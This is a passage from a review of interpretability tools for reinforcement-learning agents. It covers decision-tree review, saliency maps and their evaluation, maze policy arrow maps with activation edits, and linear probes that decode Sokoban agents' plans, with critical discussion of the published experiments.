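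Fixed questions can also leave out what a viewer most wants to know. Several students wondered why the agent hadn't spent all its money. To find out, they would have needed to compare all the purchases that used up the money, but the tree arranged purchases by estimated value and didn't group those together.

Khanna and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing decisions by picking two they knew contained faults. They also showed only five of the 20 purchases at each decision, and made nine of the ten faults more obvious. For example, they raised the predicted number of marines in one lane to 21, although the player had only four buildings to produce them. They made these choices because participants in the pilot had rarely found the subtler faults, and because it would have been difficult to compare the groups if everyone had explored different parts of the tree.

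However, these choices make the task easier than a real investigation. The only fault they left unaltered was number 6 on their list. In the results, nobody in the comparison group found fault 6, but the paper's numbering isn't entirely consistent, so this may not be the same fault. Both decisions also contained faults, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the questions lead people to see problems in a sound decision. That is a real risk, because a form that asks what to change invites an answer even when nothing needs changing.

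The three-level tool is a sensible compromise because it uses charts to narrow the search before the slow questions begin. To test it, researchers could give people a complete lost game with unaltered faults and compare fixed questions with free exploration, given equal time. They should include some games without known faults to measure false alarms.

### Letting the viewer ask

More recent work has moved towards letting viewers choose the questions. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a review tool for a Minecraft task in which a person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. The tool records the game from both players' viewpoints and from above. Afterwards, the person can replay the videos and question GPT-4, a language model with access to notes on how the agent works and a log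 of what it observed and did.

This could have helped the students who wanted to know about unspent money, but the explanations may again be invented, this time by a language model. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate. One of their agents follows a decision tree, and the log records which branch was active, so a viewer can check an answer about that agent against the log, much as Jane could check her guess against the look-ahead tree.

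Outside games, *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared two interfaces for checking an AI agent's finished work, a chat and a structured workflow view. Participants with the workflow understood the agent's process better. But in one task, the workflow did little to help people notice that the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location, because they had to question the content itself. The faults in the Tug-of-War experiment were easier to check in this respect, because each one contradicted either a rule of the game or another part of the tree.

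## Experiments on whether attribution overlays and selected clips help viewers

Viewers can't check a saliency map against a game's rules, as they could with the Tug-of-War tree, and the experts interviewed for VISITOR doubted that such maps were very useful in practice. Some researchers have shown the maps to people and measured what they understood. Others have altered the game to test a claim based on a map, or computed scores for the maps without involving viewers. In the experiments with people, well-chosen clips and charts of expected reward have helped more reliably than saliency maps.

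### Blurring one region at a time

The CoinRun maps used integrated gradients, which require access to the network's internals, whereas perturbation saliency needs only its outputs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues blur one small region of the current frame at a time and measure how much the network's output changes. Blurring mostly removes information about where things are, while covering the region with a grey square would add edges and a colour that the network might respond to.

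Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$ and $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it. The mask $M$ is strongest at the chosen pixel $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, with a standard deviation of five pixels. The altered frame mixes the two images:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M) + A(I_t) \odot M$$

The saliency of that pixel for the policy is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

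Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame altered. $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the numbers the network converts into action probabilities in its last step. For the value function, the saliency is half the squared change in the value.

Take an invented agent with three actions:

| Region blurred | Logits | Action probabilities | Saliency |
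|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | |
| Ball | 1, 1.5, 0 | 33%, 55%, 12% | 0.625 |
| Score display | 3, 2, 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 1.5 |

Blurring the ball changes the most probable action, while blurring the score display raises all three logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yet the score display gets more than twice the saliency of the ball. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did, but this means a bright spot can mark something that has no effect on the agent's choice. Squaring also removes the sign, so unlike the CoinRun display, these maps can't show whether a feature is good or bad for the agent.

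The program builds a whole map by repeating the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction. The agents receive images of 80 by 80 pixels, so each map requires 256 blurred frames, and a 2,000-frame episode requires 512,000. The program overlays the maps on the game in blue for the policy and red for the value function.

Dark regions of the map need to be interpreted as carefully as bright ones. In Pong, while the ball was approaching, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the completely predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. But these agents have a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. If the hidden state already contained the ball's path, blurring the ball would remove very little information.

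### A test with a planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could reveal when an agent plays well for the wrong reasons. They trained networks to imitate an expert agent and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. For some networks, these pixels encoded the expert's most probable action, which the network could copy, while the control networks saw random pixels. Every network scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two kinds in all three games tested.

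They then showed 31 students two Breakout videos, one of each kind of agent, first without saliency maps and then with them. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of students.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Agent that used the hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 of the 31 also recognized that the cheating agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. This is evidence that an overlay can help people without training, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the cue themselves. However, every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the videos a second time. The task was also about as easy as it could be for a saliency map. The hint pixels were foreign to the game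 and separate from everything else, but a cue that misleads a real agent may be right beside the proper one, as the wall is beside the coin in CoinRun. Even so, 13 students didn't pick the control agent.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a less encouraging experiment with Ms. Pac-Man. It used maps that highlight whole objects, such as a ghost, and are made by masking each object in turn. Participants could match the maps to the game scenes they came from, but the maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting what the agent would do.

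### Saliency maps, reward bars, or both

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran the most informative experiment on combining explanations, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants at each decision. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map but keeps its current health.

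The alternative to saliency maps was a bar chart of the rewards the agent expected. An ordinary Q-value is one number for each action, which hides the reasons for it. Anderson and colleagues split the reward into six types, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged", and trained a separate network to predict each one. The full Q-value is the sum over the types $c$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

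Suppose the agent predicts that attacking one fort will bring +120 from enemy forts and −40 from friendly ones, a total of 80, while attacking another will bring +90 and −5, a total of 85. It chooses the second. The bars show that the smaller loss from friendly forts made the difference, which the totals alone would not show.

The program made the saliency maps by changing an object's properties, instead of blurring it, and measuring the change in one reward bar. It removed the tank, turned friends into enemies, swapped large objects for small ones, swapped cities for forts, or altered health by 30%. Each of the four actions had six bars, and each bar had five kinds of map, so one decision could have 24 bars and 120 maps.

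The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course, and 97 had played strategy games for at least 10 hours. All of them saw the game, the agent's actions and the score. One group saw only these, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one also saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received.

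At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers sorted the answers into 18 categories and checked agreement in much the same way as in the StarCraft study. Each of four basic ideas, such as the agent trying to maximize its score, was worth 25%. Participants could gain a little extra for subtler points and lose a little for errors. The table gives the results of the main tests. The last column is converted from the published statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

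| Comparison of description scores | p-value | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 0.086 | 0.31 |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both the maps and the bars to do significantly better than the group with neither. They report no direct comparison between the group with both and the group with bars alone, so their results don't establish that the maps add anything to the bars. They also assigned explanations to whole sessions rather than individuals but treated every participant as independent in their tests, so the p-values may be somewhat too small.

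The descriptions show more clearly what each explanation was good for. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximized its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed that the agent was "paranoid", predicting heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, had also seen them. This was a real flaw. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its predictions still included those accidents after the random actions had stopped. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight came from groups that saw them would be about 1 in 256.

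Of the 15 people who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. The maps seem to have helped people notice this, but a count of 10 or more out of 15 would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

### The cost of showing everything

The group with both explanations described the agent best, but at three of the 14 decisions it made the worst predictions and the group with neither explanation made the best. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Participants with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, each enemy's health and which objects were friends, and some complained that they couldn't find the main factor.

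Anderson and colleagues also measured how much time each explanation added to a decision, compared with no explanation. At every decision, maps and bars together added more time than the sum of what each added alone, presumably because people had to reconcile the two displays. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

At four decisions, at least three-quarters of the group without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. At two others, every group did worse than guessing. Reward bars were also insufficient at one of these, where everyone who had only the bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they overlooked how much weight the agent gave to its own health. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people open an explanation when they want one. This would avoid clutter on easy decisions,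 but viewers who are confidently wrong might never open it.

### Choosing clips by the cost of a mistake

An overlay explains one frame, so someone still has to choose the frame. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether the choice of clips matters more than the overlay. They used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for states where a wrong action would cost the agent a lot of future reward. In the original version, the importance of a state $s$ is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

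$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Measuring the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values worked in a simple version of Pac-Man with four actions. The Atari version has nine, and the agents had almost stopped using some of them. An agent learns little about an action it rarely tries, so the lowest Q-value may be meaningless. For this experiment, Huber and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the best and second-best actions. The invented states below illustrate how the two measures differ.

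| State | Q-values of four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost close, one way out | 10, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Quiet corridor, one action hardly ever tried | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 1 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Ghost close, two equivalent ways to escape | 10, 10, 2, 1 | 9 | 0 |

The new measure correctly drops the quiet corridor, but it also drops the last state, where half the actions would be disastrous. This could happen fairly often in the Atari game because, as Huber and colleagues point out, "left" and "up-left" do the same thing in many places. Grouping equivalent actions before taking the gap would avoid the problem.

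The algorithm also skips states that are too similar to ones it has already chosen. Each summary contained five clips from 10,000 recorded steps. Each clip showed a chosen state with the ten steps before and after it, which lasts a little under three seconds at four frames per step and 30 frames per second.

Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One had the normal rewards, one received points only for power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. They recruited 133 people online and assigned them to watch selected or random clips, with or without a green saliency map. They generated the maps with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

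In the strategy task, participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent. They gained a point for each correct object and lost one for each wrong one, and the table shows their total for all three agents. In the comparison task, they chose which of two agents should play for them and earned a small bonus if they picked the one that scored more. Guessing would be right half the time.

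| What participants saw | Strategy task, points | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction in strategy task, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random clips with saliency | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected clips | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected clips with saliency | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Selected clips helped people identify the important objects, both with saliency maps (p = 0.00003) and without them (p = 0.008). In the comparison task, the clips helped people without maps (p = 0.014), but the difference among people with maps could have been due to chance (p = 0.18).

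Saliency maps produced no significant improvement in any test. The closest results were the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.062) and better written descriptions of the agents' strategies with selected clips (p = 0.088). These tests were one-sided, checking only for improvement, and two-sided tests would have given higher p-values. In the strategy task with random clips, adding the maps halved the score. The published p-value of 0.965 for an improvement implies one of about 0.035 for a decline, so the maps may have misled people, but with this many comparisons the drop could also be due to chance.

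Participants may not have used the maps much. In the strategy task, fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting, and the share was lower in the comparison task. The highlighting moved with the video, and some participants found it hard to follow. Some people in pilot tests misread it, thinking an agent was good because its highlighting was spread over many areas, when that agent hadn't yet learned what was important.

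The maps were also poor at showing why the agent chose one action over another. Huber and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, to see whether the maps would change. They did change overall, but the last layers, which turn what the network has detected into a choice of action, had too little influence on them. A different kind of map, or still frames, might have done better, but Towers and colleagues, who later asked people to identify an agent's goal, also found that clips helped and saliency maps didn't.

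### Changing the game to test a claim

A person can also read a saliency map correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps. Forty of these suggested what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, not just where it was "looking". Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

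They recommend splitting each claim into the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned, and the behaviour that should result. For example, a claim about Breakout might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognize a half-finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this is right, the same should hold when the tunnel is somewhere else.

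To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can edit details such as the score and the positions of objects. The game then draws the edited situation as it would any other. A blur, by contrast, creates an image that the game could never produce, and the network may respond to it unpredictably. But an edit can accidentally change something else that matters. For example, moving a ghost closer to the player might also block the only exit.

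In Breakout, the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, and in other tests they mirrored the wall alone or the whole scene. The saliency around the tunnel became weaker or stronger depending on the tunnel's position, and the pattern did not hold after mirroring. The original map had therefore shown something about a tunnel in that particular place, which is good evidence against a general tunnel detector. It doesn't show that the agent never aims at tunnels, because the researchers compared the saliency maps and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that had always dug on one side could have learned to aim only there.

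They ran two more tests in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent might use the score to track its place in its route. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less in every case, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed, so someone watching only the saliency map would not have noticed the problem. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27.

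The other claim, based on what the maps seemed to show, was that the agent pays more attention to enemies as they approach. Across 1,000 recorded frames, saliency had at best a weak relationship with distance. For two of the five enemies, the correlation was about −0.3, which is in the expected direction. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away themselves, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. The apparent pattern was mostly absent, and a simple check of the recorded frames, without moving any enemies, would have been enough to cast doubt on it.

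As their title suggests, Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for finding hypotheses. Their Amidar test is a good example. Few people would think of changing the score display unless a map had highlighted it, and changing it showed that the score affected how the agent played.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* found no sign in its saliency maps that its Ms. Pac-Man agents were tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agents lost nothing when a ghost caught them. They suggest that this is why the agents never learned to avoid ghosts. Retraining the agents with a penalty for being caught would test this explanation. Huber and colleagues later trained an agent with such a penalty, but they did so to give their participants agents with different strategies, not to test the explanation.

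Tests of this kind need a game whose state researchers can edit. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated edits don't work well for agents with memory. If someone moves an enemy in ViZDoom, the agent's hidden state may still contain the enemy's old position, and researchers would learn little about the agent's normal behavior from its confused response.

### Scoring maps without viewers

Testing people or editing games for every new method is slow, so developers usually compare saliency maps by computed scores. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, use three criteria that are now common:

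- Fidelity, which they call faithfulness, is how well the highlighted pixels account for the action. One measure keeps the highlighted parts of the image, replaces the rest with background, and counts how often the agent still makes the same choice. Others delete or insert pixels in order of importance and track the probability of the original action. It should fall quickly with deletion and rise quickly with insertion.
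- Sparsity is how concentrated the map is. They measure it with the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same attribution and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it.
- Robustness is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. The program tries small alterations and records the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image, so lower is better.

Their own method, VisionMask, trains a second network to produce a map for each action. The training rewards maps whose highlighted pixels lead the agent to the chosen action and whose remaining pixels leave it with no preference. The table gives some of their results for Ms. Pac-Man, in percent. LIME and RISE come from image classification, and SARFA refines the blur method and tries to exclude effects on irrelevant actions.

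| Method | Same action from highlighted pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 84.5 | 37.7 | 9.1 | 96.6 |
| RISE | 92.6 | 45.7 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Blur (Greydanus) | 46.1 | 14.2 | 0.17 | 57.4 |
| SARFA | 42.4 | 15.6 | 0.13 | 66.5 |
| VisionMask | 98.7 | 62.8 | 0.2 | 89.5 |

No single score is enough to judge an attribution method. RISE is by far the most stable method, but its sparsity of 0.59% means that it highlights almost the whole screen evenly. A uniformly grey map would be perfectly stable but give viewers no useful information.

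One plausible cause of the blur method's low fidelity is that it alters one region at a time, so it can miss combinations. For example, if either of two enemies is enough to make the agent jump, blurring just one doesn't change the action, so both enemies stay dark on the map. The fidelity score also varies widely between games, from 17% in *Super Mario Bros.* to 93% in a driving simulation, so a result from one game is little help in predicting the result in another.

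VisionMask's lead is less impressive than it looks because its training pursues nearly the same goal as the fidelity test. The agent also sees images with most of the scene missing during the test, which raises the objection that Atrey and colleagues made to blurring. It could choose the right action on such an image for reasons unrelated to how it chose that action in the full scene. Editing the game to check whether the highlighted object affects the action would be a more independent test. Zuo and colleagues give some examples of this. In one, VisionMask highlighted a plant in *Super Mario Bros.*, and when they removed the plant from the image, the agent jumped right instead of moving left.

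Another criterion is whether the highlighting is in the right place. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, point out that many maps start as a small grid from a convolutional layer, which software then stretches over the screen. Because the layer's windows overlap, the stretched grid doesn't line up exactly with the pixels it came from. By their formula, a layer with 8-pixel windows that move four pixels at a time over an 84-pixel screen puts highlights up to about four pixels out of place, which is enough to miss the ball in Breakout.

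One design begins the network with windows that don't overlap and weights each location before the later layers use it. The weights then serve as the attribution map. This requires a new agent with that design, so it can't explain an existing one. Later layers can also ignore a location with a high weight, so the weight doesn't prove that the location affected the action, and these maps need a fidelity test too.

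Researchers disagree on whether concentrated or wide highlighting is better, though they are judging different things. Zuo and colleagues consider a map good if it is concentrated. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, which compares five CoinRun agents, treats wide coverage as a strength of the agent. Its top agent's maps covered 37.6% of the image, compared with 28.1% for the lowest. But a wide map could result from a curious agent, an untrained one or a blurry attribution method, and the coverage figure alone isn't enough to tell which. The pilot participants who took scattered highlighting as a sign of skill made a similar unsupported inference.

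None of these scores measures what a viewer learns from a map. Zuo and colleagues also showed 63 people VisionMask's maps of nine decisions from three games and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent. Over 89% found them helpful. However, people can feel that they understand an agent when they don't, and the researchers describe no group without maps and no questions with right or wrong answers. They also showed only their own maps. Showing VisionMask's and RISE's maps of the same decisions to separate groups, then asking each group to predict the agent's next moves, would have tested whether a higher score makes a map more useful to a person.

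## Maze and Sokoban: views that do not follow the game clock

A replay shows only the situations the agent reached, with one picture per move, however much the network computed in between. Researchers have avoided both limits in small puzzle games. They drew a maze-solving agent's policy at every square, including squares the agent never visits. They drew a Sokoban agent's apparent plan several times before each move, while the network was still computing.

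### A policy drawn as arrows

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a randomly generated maze. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the moved coin.

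The network has no memory and takes an image of the whole maze as input, so its policy depends only on that image. The researchers can put the mouse on any open square, run the network once and read off the probabilities of its five actions (the four directions and doing nothing). The grid is 25 by 25, so covering every position takes at most 625 runs.

Five numbers per square would be unreadable, so the map turns them into one arrow. For a square $s$ with policy $\pi$, the arrow's horizontal and vertical parts are

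$$x = \pi(\text{right} \mid s) - \pi(\text{left} \mid s) \qquad y = \pi(\text{up} \mid s) - \pi(\text{down} \mid s)$$

If the agent goes right from a square with probability 0.70, left with 0.10, up with 0.15 and down with 0.05, the square's arrow is (0.60, 0.10), which is long and points almost directly right. The table compares this invented square with three others.

| Right | Left | Up | Down | Nothing | Arrow |
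|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | (0.60, 0.10) |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) |

The last two squares have no arrow, although the mouse almost always moves in one and never moves in the other. This is a serious loss because a user would especially want to look at a junction with the cheese to the left and the top-right corner to the right. Drawing a separate arrow for each direction solves the problem but makes the map much busier.

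In one published maze, the arrows near the cheese lead to it, while all the others follow a route towards the top right and stop short of the corner. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, so a single replay would have shown only one of these behaviours. The map is also biased, because it gives every square equal prominence. A strange arrow in a dead end may not matter if the mouse rarely goes there.

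To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some square. They used three distances in each maze to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which is odd because the mouse has to walk around the walls. Looking at a handful of maps is a good way to come up with this idea, but it isn't enough to establish it.

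### Moving the cheese and watching the channels

The project's tools also include a maze editor and an activation viewer. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The viewer shows a channel as a coloured grid, and the user can move the cheese in the editor and see whether a coloured patch moves with it. A recorded episode doesn't allow this comparison because the cheese stays in one place.

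Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese. To check this, they replaced these channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

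In a bolder test, the researchers planted a false cheese by setting one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, well above what real cheese produces, and leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't work everywhere, and it was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from the route to the top right.

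To measure this, they took the probability of each correct action on the direct path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps and $a_i$ is the action that continues along the path from square $s_i$. The average over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step probabilities, so at 0.647 the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695, 2.6% of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find with the viewer. The CoinRun researchers had the same problem when they tried to blind their agent to buzzsaws.

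The arrow map is particularly useful for judging edits, because subtracting the old arrows from the new ones shows where the policy changed. Mini and colleagues used it with what they call a cheese vector. They ran the network with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Then they added a multiple $\alpha$ of this difference at every square:

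$$\text{new activations} = \text{activations} + \alpha \times (\text{with cheese} - \text{without cheese})$$

Subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, while adding it ($\alpha = +1$) had little effect. The vector seems to represent cheese being visible at that spot, since adding it should have had some effect if it represented how much the agent wants cheese. On this reading, subtracting the vector removes the information that cheese is there, and adding it gives the rest of the network no new information. Consistent with this, subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image.

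### Three rounds of computation per move

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled room. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push against a wall can make the level unsolvable. An arrow map would be impractical because each arrangement of the boxes would need its own map, and a room with 40 open squares allows 91,390 arrangements.

The agents in the Sokoban studies also have memory. Their design, called DRC, has three recurrent layers, and the network runs through them three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. Every layer keeps a grid the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers for each square, and updates it at each tick. The designers gave the network no rules for predicting the results of its moves and no search procedure. It still plays very well, and it solves more levels if it gets extra ticks before its first move. This led researchers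 to suspect that it plans ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. They chose two facts about each square in advance:

- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does
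- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does

Each has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The right answers depend on the future, so the researchers let the agent finish each episode and then labelled the earlier steps. A probe multiplies the 32 numbers at a square by a list of weights for each answer, and predicts the answer with the highest total:

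$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations at the square and $w_k$ is the list of weights for answer $k$. The probe has 160 weights, too few to compute a route on its own.

Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Accuracy would be misleading, because for box pushes the right answer is "never" on roughly nine squares in ten. They calculated F1 for each of the five answers and averaged the results, so a probe that always predicts "never" scores about 0.2. For comparison, they trained probes of the same size on the raw board. The table gives averages of their published scores for the second layer.

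| What the probe predicts | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, 3×3 squares | Board, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next box push | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent's next approach | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The probes on the network score far higher than the probes on the raw board, so the network has computed something about the future that isn't obvious from the nearby squares. Including the neighbouring squares in the input doubles the score of the probes on the raw board but hardly improves the ones on the network. The network therefore seems to store its prediction for each square at that square, which justifies drawing the predictions on the board.

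### A plan that changes before the agent moves

The display puts an arrow on every square from which the probe predicts a push and leaves the others blank. The arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets. The network updates its grids at every tick, so the display can show three boards for each game frame.

In one hand-built level, the arrows after the first tick follow the shortest route from a box to a target, but the agent could never get into position to push the box that way. From the next tick, the arrows shift to a longer route that works. These changes begin while the first frame is on screen, so the replay would show an agent that hasn't moved yet. In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target for three ticks, then one route switches to a different target over the next two.

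Individual arrows in these pictures can be wrong. The second-layer probe makes an error on about 8% of pushes, either missing the push or getting its direction wrong. With around six arrows per board, that is roughly one error every two boards. If a route has a gap, the user can't tell whether the network's plan is incomplete or the probe made a mistake. Bush and colleagues suspect that most errors occur because the network is still working on its plan, since the errors almost always disappear later in the episode.

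They also measured how plans develop in 1,000 episodes. They forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more and more closely over those ticks. This is stronger evidence than the hand-built levels provide, because they designed those levels to make the plans easy to see.

The view within a move can also explain odd behavior in the replay. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that their DRC agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops began in the first five steps. The plan decoded with the probe was worse at the start of a loop (an F1 score of 51%) than at similar times without one (68%). The score then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared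 with 0.60 outside loops.

The faster improvement could simply mean that a bad plan has more room to improve. More convincingly, when Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced loops with waiting in another test, the agent then took the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The agent seems to walk in circles to get more ticks, but someone who had only the replay would probably think it was making a mistake.

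### Why a readable plan may not be the one in use

A probe finds information in the activations, but the network may have computed that information for another reason, or as a by-product, and chosen its move without it. Researchers can test this by changing the activations so that the probe decodes a different plan and checking whether the agent follows the new plan.

Bush and colleagues did this in levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with the weights of untrained, random probes.

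| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better than the control, in which random edits pushed the agent onto the other route up to a third of the time. With only two routes available, almost any disturbance might do that. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of just 25 designs.

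Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels. They raised the score of the chosen direction to a fixed target instead of adding the same amount each time, and counted how often the agent's next action changed as intended. In the last column, an edit is successful if any of the three other directions worked.

| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked | Any of three directions worked |
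|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of next box push | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's next move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but editing the representation it detects in the network hardly affects the agent. Drawing the probe's predictions on the board would therefore produce a plausible display of something that may play little part in the agent's choices. The last column is less impressive than it looks, because three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87% of the time.

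The two studies' results on the agent's own movements seem to conflict, since edits worked over 90% of the time in one and 7.1% of the time in the other. But the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues blocked a whole route in a level built for the test, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square in a crowded level and left the rest of the plan intact. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the information, because the edit may have been too small or may have contradicted what the network stored elsewhere.

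### Reading the channels directly

Later work makes this explanation more likely. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by eye, as Mini and colleagues had done for the maze. They found that 59 hold planned moves. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, the activation is high on every square where a box will move right. A tool can display these channels without a probe.

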